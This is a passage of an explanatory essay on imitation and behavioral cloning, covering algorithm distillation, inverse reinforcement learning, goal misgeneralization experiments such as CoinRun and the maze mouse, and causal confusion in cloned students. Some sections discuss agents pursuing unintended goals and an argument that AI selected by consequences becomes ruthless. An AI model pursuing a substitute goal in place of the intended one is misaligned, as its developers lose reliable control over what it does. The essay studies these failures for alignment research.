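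$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\!\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right)$$

Here *n* counts the tasks, *o* is the agent's current observation, and *h* is the record of earlier observations, actions and rewards. This is behavioral cloning with a very long "situation". The teacher improves over time, so a student that predicts the teacher's next action well has to predict what a slightly more skilled agent than the one in its context would do.

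In the simplest task, Dark Room, the player has 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a 9-by-9 room and gets a reward of 1 whenever it is on the goal. A harder task hides a key and a door, which have 81² = 6,561 possible combinations of positions. A third task uses camera images from a three-dimensional maze. The researchers collected 2,000 histories for each room task and 4,000 for the maze.

At test time, the student started with an empty context and fixed weights. It explored, found the goal and returned to it more efficiently in later episodes. In the room tasks it did as well as a model that learned to adapt by training directly on rewards, and in the maze it came within 13% of that model. A student trained only on expert play failed to explore or improve in most tasks. When both students were given a record of a mediocre player, the one trained on expert play stayed at about that player's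 level, while the one trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal.

The context had to cover two to four episodes for near-optimal results. With much less, the student couldn't see any improvement to continue.

The student also learned in fewer steps than its teachers, although the teachers ended up slightly better. Its speed came from how the researchers recorded the histories, not from a stronger desire for the reward. In the room tasks, 100 copies of each teacher practiced at once and pooled what they learned, but the researchers saved each copy's history separately. Each history therefore showed a player improving much faster than it could have from its own experience alone. When the researchers used a teacher with only one copy and kept every tenth episode, the student again learned faster than the teacher.

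A test with ten slot machines gives better evidence that the student responds to rewards. During training, the odd-numbered machines paid out more 95% of the time. The researchers then made the even-numbered machines better 95% of the time, and the student still found the good ones nearly as well as its teacher did. A student that had only learned to prefer odd numbers would have failed. The student's behavior is goal-directed in the adaptive sense, even though rewards appeared in its training only as text.

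But the student may have learned something simpler than a learning algorithm. In Dark Room, it could search the room and then go back to wherever the reward appeared. In the key-and-door test, most combinations of key and door locations were new, but with 2,000 training histories and 81 squares, each square would have held the key about 25 times. The student only had to remember two locations in a familiar kind of task.

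Longer histories could test more than this, but they take a lot of compute to process. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) points out that a history may run to millions of steps, and that the compute a transformer needs grows with the square of the length. A history 1,000 times longer takes about a million times as much compute. The paper uses Mamba instead, which avoids this quadratic growth.

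### Can fixed weights imitate years of learning?

The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence. In March 2026, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model can't acquire a demanding version of this ability through imitation. In his version, a learner forms new concepts and then uses them to form others, as people did when they invented mathematics.

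Byrnes imagines a transformer that watches a game-playing network learn an Atari game from scratch over a million steps. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue. Byrnes doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next ten million steps and discover strategies its teacher never showed. The teacher improved by changing its weights millions of times, each change building on earlier ones. The student would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary activations.

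An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could copy a teacher's learning, since one of those programs is the teacher's learning algorithm. A transformer can only learn the closest approximation that fits in its own layers. According to Byrnes, the only practical way to find out what millions of updates would produce is to perform them, and a system that does so is running the learning algorithm instead of imitating it. Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a small number of updates.

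Byrnes made a similar point about people in the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a February 2026 essay about artificial superintelligence. Suppose a language model is trained on the diaries of 1,000 people who each spend a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. Byrnes expects it to learn category theory and the usual beginners' mistakes, but not a general sense-making process that would let it invent a field nobody has written about.

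One reply is that a language model can reason for much longer than one pass through its layers by writing notes. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens performs a million layer computations in sequence.

But the notes carry little information. If there are 100,000 possible tokens, each one holds at most about 17 bits, and 10,000 of them hold at most about 21 kilobytes. A small network with a million 16-bit weights stores 2 megabytes. The transformer also keeps its activations for earlier tokens, which hold far more, but its early layers can use what its later layers computed only through the written text.

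Byrnes's main answer to this reply is about understanding. Byrnes predicts that a model whose training data contained no linear algebra couldn't build on several linear algebra textbooks placed in its context. Each new pass would start with the same weights, and the interconnected concepts would be just as unfamiliar. More notes would add text without helping the model understand it. In the comments under *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes compares this to a relay of competent adults from before linear algebra existed. Each works for one hour and leaves notes for the next, and none has enough time to absorb the ideas and add to them.

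Defenders of long contexts say that a model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, and that training on rewards could encourage this. It could also write several explanations of the same idea and use whichever helped. On this view, the stored activations would serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes doubts that any explanation could make a whole field intelligible in a single pass.

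Neither side had a direct test. Byrnes noted that nobody had trained a model without linear algebra, and the relay is only an analogy, since we can infer little from what a person can absorb in an hour about what a large network can absorb in one pass. Byrnes suggested an easier experiment for algorithm distillation, which is to end the recorded histories while the teacher is still improving and see whether the student surpasses the best play it had seen. One reader built a small network that copied 50 steps of a slot-machine learner and went on learning successfully until step 100. This is a mild success, because later learning in that task depends little on earlier learning.

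I think Byrnes is right that a student with frozen weights is very unlikely to repeat a long learning process update by update. But it may not need to, as with search. The student in Dark Room didn't need its teacher's weight updates because the tasks had a short solution, and many new problems that people solve may have short solutions too. Byrnes's argument is most convincing for learning in which hundreds of new concepts depend on each other.

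The argument is also more about frozen weights than about imitation. Critics point out that if a model fails to grow as people do, it is imitating them badly. Developers could instead let a student's weights keep changing after training, and use imitation to choose the rule for changing them. Byrnes agrees that this could work in principle if the developers started with a family of learning algorithms that included the teacher's.

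### Choosing without a teacher

Even a student that can keep learning needs a way to decide which of its new ideas to keep. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says that in practice an AI could do something as impressive as founding a company or inventing a science only by imitating people who know how or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. Byrnes calls the second method consequentialism.

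Imitation gives little guidance in a field with no human examples. Existing records don't show which of two untried bridge designs is better, but building both might, because one may fall down. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. If they kept whatever ideas seemed right to them, their errors would accumulate. To make lasting progress, they would have to select ideas by testing their consequences.

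The results of the small search experiments fit this claim. Searchformer became more efficient than A\* only after its developers selected searches by their results. The Countdown models solved problems that none of their teachers could solve, after training based on whether they succeeded.

However, a student can also learn by imitation to check consequences. The Countdown model learned from its teachers to compare each result with the target, and it did so on problems it had never seen, before anyone rewarded it for a correct answer. The student in the slot-machine test also used rewards to choose machines that its training had favored less. In both cases the measure of success was part of the input. An inventor in a new field often has to work out what counts as success, and these experiments don't show whether a student could learn to do that by imitation.

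Byrnes's larger worry is that selection by consequences would make an AI ruthless. Some commenters reply that human inventors also learn from consequences and most aren't ruthless, so a good imitator might copy their restraint along with their method. Byrnes answers that the human records would influence the AI less as it learned more. If each round of learning added as much material as the original records contained, those records would be a tenth of the total after nine rounds.

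One commenter suggests that developers could keep training the AI's character throughout, so that character training never became a negligible share of the total. That would stop the dilution, but the developers would still have to work out what good character requires in fields that didn't exist when they began.

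## Which goal the student pursues when circumstances change

A student that has learned to search, or to learn from feedback, still needs a goal. In the Countdown and slot-machine experiments, the input specified what counted as success. Most demonstrations contain only situations and actions, so the student has to learn the teacher's goal from the teacher's actions, but the same actions can serve many goals.

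### Many goals behind the same actions

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, describe a problem they call degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behavior optimal. They also worked out which ones. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result: a reward function R fits the teacher's policy π if and only if, for every action *a*,

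$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

Here R lists the reward in each state, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. P_π and P_a give the probabilities of moving from one state to another under the teacher's policy and under action *a*. The inequality means that the teacher never gains by taking action *a* once and then returning to its policy.

In the coin example, the coin always lies at the right-hand end of the player's row, so rewards for touching the coin, for reaching the end of the row, and for reaching any square on the right-hand edge all satisfy this condition. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies it, because every action is then equally good, including going right.

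Amin and Singh point out that some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes what the agent does. The rest comes from watching the agent in too few environments. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at square y and pass through y when that doesn't lengthen the route. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y is 4, and the agent settles at y, it must value y. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

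An experimenter with complete control over where each action leads could find all the rewards quickly. The experimenter pairs up the squares and lets the agent choose one from each pair, which halves the list of possible favorites each time. For 100 squares, it takes about seven environments to find the favorite and seven more to find the least favorite. With another seven, the experimenter can place every other square on the scale between them to within 1%, by having the agent choose between that square and a gamble between the best and the worst. In a more realistic test, Amin and Singh could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where one square was worth 10 and five others were worth 1. When they watched the agent in a single maze, even their best estimate was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

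Teachers that vary their actions reveal more about their reward, because the probabilities of their actions show how much better one action is than another. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies teachers whose choices are random to a known degree. Demonstrations from a single environment still fit many possible rewards, but demonstrations from two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, can determine the reward up to a constant.

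Inverse reinforcement learning has an explicit rule for choosing among the rewards that could explain the teacher's behavior. Ng and Russell suggest preferring rewards under which the teacher's policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. Behavioral cloning has no variable for the reward, so it does not choose among possible rewards.

### Incompetence and the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization requires the student to act competently in the new situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls it capability misgeneralization when the student stops acting sensibly. If the coin moves, a student that bumps back and forth against a wall shows capability misgeneralization, while a planner that walks efficiently to the end of the row where the coin used to be has the wrong goal.

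Incompetence and a wrong goal need different remedies. If a student plans with an internal model of how its actions change the world, improving that model should make it more competent. But if the student is planning toward the wrong goal, the improvement will make it reach that goal more reliably.

Langosco and colleagues produced several examples of goal misgeneralization, all in agents trained by reinforcement learning rather than cloning, typically on 100,000 computer-generated levels. In CoinRun, where agents ran past a coin that had been moved and on to the end of the level, the wrong goal could have been "go right" or "go to the end wall". When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent walked through it and kept going right in all 114 trials. However, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values at the wall, so two parts of the same network had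 learned different substitutes for the coin.

In a maze game, the agent was a mouse, and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers then moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. When they instead trained the agent with the cheese placed at random in a region around the corner, it still relied on location unless the region was quite large.

In another maze, the agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training was consistent with pursuing either the color or the shape.

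The last game rewarded the agent for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many it was carrying.

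### Testing for a goal

Langosco and colleagues used an "agents and devices" test to tell the two kinds of failure apart. The test compares how well a goal and a fixed rule predict a path. In the agent model, the player is heading for some square, and every square is equally likely to be the goal at first. In the device model, the player follows a table that gives one move for each kind of square it might face, such as an open square or a wall. Both models allow for some random moves.

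The test used scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid, not trained networks. The scores below are negative log probabilities, so a lower score means a better prediction.

| Scripted path | Agent model | Device model | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its usual place, player goes to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 99.99% |
| Goal moved, player goes to the old place | 14.1 | 30 | 99.99% |
| Start moved, player wanders until it finds its usual path | 72 | 69 | 6.74% |
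| Goal moved, player goes to the new place | 10.5 | 30.5 | 99.99% |

The test therefore distinguishes a player pursuing the wrong goal from one pursuing no goal. But it measures goal-directedness only in the predictive sense, and the result depends on which rules count as devices. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not show whether the agents search internally, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

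Familiar behavior may also be too simple for the test to distinguish the two models. In the coin example, suppose the player starts out facing right and makes no random moves. Its four steps to the right use two entries in the device's table, one for an open square ahead and one for the coin. With four possible moves per entry, one table in 16 fits, so the device model gives the path a probability of about 6%. The agent model gives it nearly the same probability, about 5%, mostly because one of the 25 possible goal squares makes this walk the only shortest route. A path that turns a corner in open space would rule out the device model, because the square ahead looks the same before and after the turn, so no table fits.

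### What cloned students have shown so far

No published study appears to have run the agents-and-devices test or the moved-coin experiment on a cloned policy. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) cloned CoinRun players, using 1,000 states from each of 64 levels, and tested the clones on 2,000 other levels. But it measured how well the clones predicted the teacher's actions, which does not show whether they would go to the coin if it were moved.

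The closest evidence comes from robot arms trained by imitation. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) changed the scenes in the LIBERO household tasks. When they replaced a bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. The models OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded when the object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 had some success up to about 0.4. A model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on failed when instructed to do both.

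An arm that reaches for the old location resembles the mouse that runs to the old corner, but the mouse could find its way there through mazes it had never seen. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) kept the task the same and changed the arm's starting pose. Success fell from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0, and from 97.1% to 37.2% for a version of OpenVLA. A robot that was competently pursuing a location should usually get there from a different starting pose. Some of these failures may come from unfamiliar camera images, but they suggest that the arms had partly memorized a movement, which would make them examples of incompetence at least as much as of a wrong goal.

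A direct test would be easy to set up. Researchers could train a CoinRun teacher to go to the coin wherever it is, record the teacher only on levels with the coin at the end, clone it from those recordings, and then move the coin. The teacher would have the right goal, so any difference between its behavior and the student's would come from the copying.

### Students that learned to experiment

Some cloned students do adapt. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a student that had only watched experiments could later run its own and use the results.

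The simplest environment has five variables, A to E, some of which affect others. These connections change every episode. The teacher spends five steps experimenting, setting each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observing the others. It then learns which variable to maximize and takes the action that does this best. The student, a transformer with a memory of the episode so far, learned by behavioral cloning to predict the teacher's actions.

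In the training data, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test, E depended most strongly on D, or on another variable that acted through D. The student ran its experiments, found the new connection and used it, earning close to the maximum reward. A student that had only memorized which variables affected E in training would have had no reason to change D.

A simple shortcut might also have worked, such as finding the variable whose change moved E the most and pushing it in the helpful direction. This often gives the right answer, but not always, because the environment weakens negative values to a fifth of their size. For example, suppose setting A to 4 raises E by 3, while setting D to −4 lowers E by only 1. The shortcut picks A, but D is the better choice because setting it to 4 avoids the weakening and raises E by 5. The student's actions matched the teacher's significantly better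 than they matched those of this shortcut, two rules based on correlations, or a cruder shortcut that repeated whichever action had given the best result.

Several things made this possible:

- **The student could act.** When Lampinen and colleagues removed the experiments from training and testing, performance was much worse. Letting the student watch the variables without changing them helped only a little.
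- **The records showed experiments and their results.** The student saw what happened after each of the teacher's interventions, so it could learn how the teacher's final choice depended on them.
- **The training data were varied.** The original data covered 1,277 patterns of connections. With 428 patterns the student adapted less well, and with 195 it adapted poorly and began to overfit.

The student also adapted its experiments to each episode. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the student tested exactly those five, even in combinations it had never seen in training. Students trained only on linear relationships still earned over 75% of the best possible reward when the relationships became nonlinear.

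These systems are small and artificial, and the researchers had enough data that the student never saw an episode twice. The student was also told its goal, and the test changed the means of reaching it. The test therefore shows that cloning can pass on a flexible way of pursuing a named goal, which is goal-directed behavior in the adaptive sense, but not what the student would pursue if nobody named a goal.

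### When the teacher gives reasons

Another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues comes closer to that question. The player has to pick up the odd one out from a group of objects that may differ in color, shape or texture. In the training data, the correct object was unique in all three, so no one could tell from the teacher's choices which feature mattered. The choice between the yellow gem and the red line is ambiguous in the same way.

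The students had to predict both the teacher's actions and a short explanation of each result. For some students, the explanations mentioned only shape; for others, only color or only texture. In the test, one object had a unique shape, another a unique color and a third a unique texture. Students tended to choose the object that was unique in the feature their explanations had mentioned.

So a stated reason can determine which goal the student learns even when the actions can't, presumably even if the reason is false. A teacher that chose by color but gave shape as its reason would probably have produced students that chose by shape.

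Explanations also helped students learn harder versions of the game, in which the player had to find the important feature by experiment, using a wand that could change an object's color, shape or texture. Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, with four example games in the prompt. When the examples included explanations and written reasoning, the model could identify the important feature even if that feature had never been important in the examples. Without the explanations and reasoning, it did not generalize this way.

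The teacher's failed experiments also mattered. In the main version, the teacher tested color, shape and texture in every game. In another version, it stopped as soon as it found the right feature. In that version, when the examples left out games where texture was the right feature, they never showed the teacher testing texture or running more than one failed experiment, and the model did drastically worse.

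### What a versatile student must know

Richens and colleagues proved that one can recover a model of the environment from a versatile policy's choices alone, so their theorem applies to clones as well as reward-trained agents.

Suppose someone wants to know how often pressing a button opens a door. They give the policy a goal it can achieve either by stepping left and then pressing the button ten times with the door opening at most *k* times, or by stepping right and then pressing ten times with the door opening more than *k* times. If the door opens 30% of the time, the chance of at most two openings is 38%, and the chance of at most three is 65%. A good policy therefore steps right when *k* is 2 and left when *k* is 3. From this switch, the person can infer that the probability is near 0.3.

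Cloned students often sample their actions at random, which the original proof does not cover. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* extends the proof to such policies, provided that they achieve each goal more than half as often as the best possible policy would. The estimate becomes less precise, with the maximum error rising from about 0.11 to about 0.19 in the earlier example with 51 stages and an event that happens half the time.

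Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that failed completely at some goals, in a small random environment with 20 states. The theorem gives no useful guarantee for such agents, but the method still recovered the environment with a low average error, as long as the agents did well on average over long sequences of goals.

The theorem applies to a clone only if the clone generalizes. A robot that can't combine two tasks it already knows falls far short of that condition.

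The theorem does not establish which goal a student pursues. Richens and colleagues present it as completing a set of three problems. Planning starts from an environment and a goal and finds a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an environment and a policy and finds a goal. Their method starts from a policy and its goals, which the method itself supplies, and finds the environment. The planner aimed at the coin and the planner aimed at the end of the row could have equally accurate maps of the grid.

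A student that knows enough to reach new goals may still not know enough to cope with a changed environment. If two things always change together, the student can plan well without knowing whether one causes the other, but it needs to know once somebody interferes with one of them.

### Data that favor the teacher's goal

The most useful demonstrations are those where the plausible goals call for different actions, and even a few of them can have a large effect. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization.

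Training cases that distinguish the real goal from a substitute can be too rare to correct the student. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues analyzed this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for reinforcement learning with total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If only 1% of training levels distinguish the two goals, an agent that ignores the difference loses at most 0.01 in average reward. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible result may therefore leave the agent pursuing the substitute. In cloning, the loss from a mistake has no such limit, because it keeps growing as the student becomes more confident in the wrong action. Cloning could therefore be better at correcting a rare mistake, but only if the teacher's records include a case that exposes it.

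Abdel Sadek and colleagues recommend training on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible reward, and they prove that an idealized version of this prevents goal misgeneralization. A similar approach to cloning would find situations where students with equally low loss act differently, and have the teacher demonstrate what to do in them.

Varied goals help if the student can see which goal applies, as it could in the five-variable experiment. If the records mix goals without labels, the student has to infer from context which teacher it is imitating, as in the marble example.

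Recoveries from error can show that the teacher was pursuing some outcome and not just repeating a movement, but they can't by themselves show which outcome. A misaligned grasp can leave a robot in a position that no demonstration covers, so developers often ask the teacher to demonstrate what to do from the positions the student reaches. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this method interactive imitation. In the coin example, suppose a gust of wind pushes the player down a row. The teacher steps back up at some point on its way to the coin, which rules out the "go right" rule. The planner aimed at the end of the starting row would recover in the same way, so the coin still has to move to rule that planner out.

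A teacher that rarely makes mistakes may give the student few examples of recovering from them. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with cloning of optimal routes in a navigation task, and attributes the better generalization of reinforcement learning partly to its experience of bad actions. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) found that clones did better on new levels when some information about the task was withheld from their teachers. A teacher that has to search for the goal shows the student how to search, which can help the student when the goal is somewhere new.

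## Teachers with hidden knowledge, and students that take their own actions as evidence

Withholding information from a teacher may improve its clones, because a fully informed teacher acts on facts that the student never sees. The records omit these facts, so even a student that predicts its teacher as well as possible can act badly. In causal confusion, by contrast, the student can see the real reason for an action but relies on something else.

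### Two doors

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the problem using two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. The teacher knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. The records show which box the teacher opened and what was in it, but not what the teacher knew beforehand.

Half the records are "left, prize" and half are "right, prize". The best possible predictor assigns 50% to each door and, once a door is opened, 100% to finding the prize behind it. Both predictions are correct when the teacher chooses the door. When the student chooses, it opens each door half the time, wherever the prize is. It then predicts the prize with probability 1, although the true chance is 1/2.

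Write θ for the side the prize is on and *a* for the door. The teacher opens the left door with probability 1 if the prize is there and 0 if it isn't, so after "left", Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\theta = \text{left} \mid a = \text{left}) = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1$$

That inference is sound when the teacher chose the door, because the prize's location caused the choice. The student chose without knowing the location, so its choice is no evidence about it. In causal inference, do(*a*) stands for an action that something has set from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The correct formula for the student is

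$$P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a)) = P(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Ortega and colleagues call the mistake an auto-suggestive delusion, in which a model treats an action it generated as evidence of something that only the original actor could have known. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model that guesses that someone called Maxwell wrote a research paper. People who name an author usually know who it was, so the model continues as if Maxwell were known to be the author.

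### Losing and trying the same thing again

The delusion does no harm when the student opens only one door, because nobody without the teacher's knowledge could win more than half the time, but it becomes harmful when the student has to choose again.

Ortega and colleagues simulated five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The student sees only its own past plays and payouts.

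Suppose the student plays machine 3 and loses. The teacher is six times as likely to play machine 3 when it is the best machine as when it isn't. A student that mistakes its own play for the teacher's therefore multiplies its odds that machine 3 is the best by 6. The loss then divides those odds by 3, so they end up twice as high as before the play. A student that treats its play as an intervention leaves out the factor of 6, so its odds fall to a third of what they were.

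In one of the published runs, a student of the first kind played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only 5 times. Students of the second kind tried several machines and were mostly playing the best one by the end of each of the three runs.

Better feedback can overcome the delusion. If the best machine paid out 95% of the time and the others 5%, a loss would divide the odds by 19, which outweighs the factor of 6. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) ran a similar game for 2,000 rounds, varying the noise in the teacher's choices and in the feedback. A slight change in either noise level could turn a clone that matched its teacher into one that picked a machine at random and played it forever. Clones coped with a wider range of feedback noise when the teacher made more mistakes, which makes sense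 because a careless teacher's choices are weaker evidence.

They also tested simulated running robots that had to match a target speed, which changed every episode. In one task, the teacher saw the target, while the student saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow. A student could work out the target from its recent history, but giving cloned students the last five steps made them perform worse on average. The history also included their own past actions, which they treated as the teacher's. This mistake offers another explanation for some cases of the copycat problem.

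### Feedback on the student's own actions

The remedy in *Shaking the foundations* has the student act during training while the teacher comments. Each round goes as follows:

1. The student gives a probability for each action the teacher might take next.
2. The student picks its own action from those probabilities. This action, and not the teacher's, goes into the history.
3. The teacher, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what it would have done.
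4. Training penalizes the student according to the probability it gave the teacher's answer.

If *ā_t* is the teacher's answer at step *t*, and *a* and *o* are the student's earlier actions and their observed results, the loss for that step is

$$-\log \pi_{\text{student}}(\bar a_t \mid a_{<t},\, o_{<t})$$

This looks like the cloning loss, but the actions in the history are now the student's own. They aren't based on hidden knowledge, so a student that minimizes the loss learns not to draw conclusions from them. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough student converges on the teacher's action probabilities given do(*a*) for every past action. They call the method counterfactual teaching, because the teacher says what it would have done in the student's place. The student learns to predict results from what actually happens.

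In the two-door example, the student sometimes opens the left door and finds the frog. The teacher then says "right", and the student learns to switch doors. The original records could not have taught it this, because the teacher never found a frog.

DAgger, a standard algorithm for interactive imitation, collects similar feedback to cover situations missing from the demonstrations. The better a student predicts its teacher, the less it needs feedback for this purpose. But when the teacher has hidden knowledge, even a student that predicts the teacher perfectly needs the feedback.

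Swamy and colleagues proved that this kind of training can eventually match the teacher's average reward under two main conditions. The history must gradually reveal the hidden fact, and the teacher must be able to recover from the student's early mistakes. Plain cloning lacks this guarantee because an early mistake can distort everything the student infers afterward.

More demonstrations can't replace the feedback. Suppose the student opens the left door during training, but the recorded teacher opened the right one. The recording can't show what would have happened next. The trainer could switch to another recording that starts with "left", but in all of those the prize was on the left. Even a dataset with every possible recording would have this problem. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called training such a student from recordings alone an open question, and said the answer would need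 assumptions about what the teacher knew.

Cloning works if the teacher has no hidden knowledge. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), a small language model copied an algorithm that chooses among slot machines using only past plays and payouts, and performed about as well as the algorithm. The student had all the information its teacher had used, so the teacher's past choices gave it no extra information about which machine was best.

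### A teacher that never needs to look

Feedback from an informed teacher doesn't teach the student to seek information the teacher already has. Suppose the player can look through a keyhole before opening a door, for a small penalty. Someone who doesn't know where the prize is should look first. The teacher already knows, so it never looks and never tells the student to look. Counterfactual teaching would stop the student from treating its own actions as evidence of where the prize is, but the student would still open the first door at random.

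Imitation learning researchers call this kind of shortfall the imitation gap. The student learns an average of what teachers with different information would do, which may be much worse than what a sensible person without the information would do. A reward for finding the prize would favor looking, if the student tried looking at least occasionally.

### Choosing badly because others would have

Douglas and colleagues describe a second problem, predictor-policy incoherence, which can arise even if the student sees everything its teachers saw. It affects models that learn from players of mixed ability and then have to play like a winner. For example, developers may label each game in the training data as a win or a loss, put the "win" label at the start of a new game, and let the model predict the moves.

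In their example, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Choosing three diamonds always wins, so it is the best strategy. Any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and every other sequence loses.

Suppose all the players in the records chose at random. Of those who started with a diamond, a quarter went on to choose two more and won. Of those who started with a heart, half won. So the probability that a winner had started with a diamond is

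$$\frac{\frac12 \times \frac14}{\frac12 \times \frac14 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac13$$

A model that predicts winners accurately therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. If it started with a diamond, it would always choose the next two diamonds, because every winner who started that way did. But its first choice reflects how often the random players who started with a diamond failed to choose the next two, so it usually passes over a good plan that it would have completed.

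Retraining the model on its own winning games corrects this. The records now come from a player that always follows through, so starting with a diamond looks better each time:

| Player | Starts with a diamond | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 50% | 37.5% |
| Model predicting winners | 33% | 67% |
| After one round of retraining | 50% | 75% |
| After two rounds | 67% | 83% |
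| After three rounds | 80% | 90% |

Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this process leads to an optimal policy in any finite game that ends in a win or a loss, as long as the original players at least occasionally tried every action in every situation. The proof assumes that the model fits its data perfectly each time. Like Searchformer's later training, the process also selects by results. A model that perfectly predicts good players can therefore play poorly, and much of its improvement comes from information about how its own choices work out.

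Retraining a model on its own games can also cure it of auto-suggestive delusions, without a teacher. If the student with the two doors records its own attempts, "left, frog" is as common as "left, prize", and the next student learns that choosing left has a 1/2 chance of winning the prize. This works only if the recorded outcomes are real. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's text simply goes back into its training data, retraining will confirm its delusions.

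### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Both problems showed up in small experiments by Douglas and colleagues. In the first, a padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one at a time until the switches match a secret code. Ten digits of the code are always the same, and five change every game. The experts in the recorded games know the whole code, so they never need to try a combination twice or go back. A transformer trained on these games learned to predict that the lock would open once it had flipped the last few switches, whether or not they were right.

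The researchers measured how far the model's expectation of success was from the truth. The trained model scored 1.386, about the same as a model that was certain of success when the real chance was one in four. After further training on its own attempts, labeled with their real results, it scored 0.177.

However, it opened the lock only slightly more often, 17.1% of the time instead of 16.3%. A player that flips each of the five unknown switches at most once, as the experts did, passes through at most 6 of their 32 combinations, or 19%. Correcting the model's expectations apparently did little to widen its search. A model trained only on random attempts opened the lock 0.05% of the time, so training on expert games had still helped a great deal.

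The tic-tac-toe experiment tested predictor-policy incoherence. A model learned from all 255,168 possible games, most of them badly played, and then predicted the moves of a winner against a random opponent. Counting a draw as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it moved first. Two rounds of training on its own games raised this to 0.83. Its score when moving second also rose, from 0.62 to 0.68, although it moved first in all the new training games.

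These results support the prediction that such training improves play. The researchers' measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05 and then rose to 4.63, so the results don't show incoherence disappearing. The theory predicts a decline only in the long run. The model also remained far from an ideal player, who would beat a random opponent almost every time when moving first.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes deliberately leave these weaknesses in place, because a model that misjudges what its actions will achieve may be less able to carry out a long and dangerous plan. This protection would be fragile, because developers make models more useful by training them further on their own results, and that training tends to remove the weaknesses.

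### When a hidden cause does no harm

A student can sometimes do as well as its teacher even when the teacher acts on something the student can't see. If a driver picks between two equally good routes according to mood, a clone that picks at random with the same frequencies will do just as well. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) gives a test for whether a student can count on matching its teacher's results. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause, hidden or not, to each of its effects.

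First, erase the arrows that lead out of the action. Any remaining connection between the action and the outcome must come from something other than the action's own effects, such as a common cause. Then look for a set of inputs Z, all visible to the student, that blocks every such connection. In symbols, with X for the action and Y for the outcome, the condition is

$$(Y \perp X \mid Z) \text{ in the diagram without arrows out of } X$$

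If such a set exists, a student that copies the teacher's action probabilities given Z gets the same distribution of outcomes. If none exists, the diagram alone doesn't guarantee that the student can match the teacher. Zhang and colleagues show that a match is sometimes still possible, depending on the particular frequencies in the records, though the student may have to choose actions at different frequencies than the teacher does. Plain cloning passes the test when the student sees everything that influenced the teacher's action.

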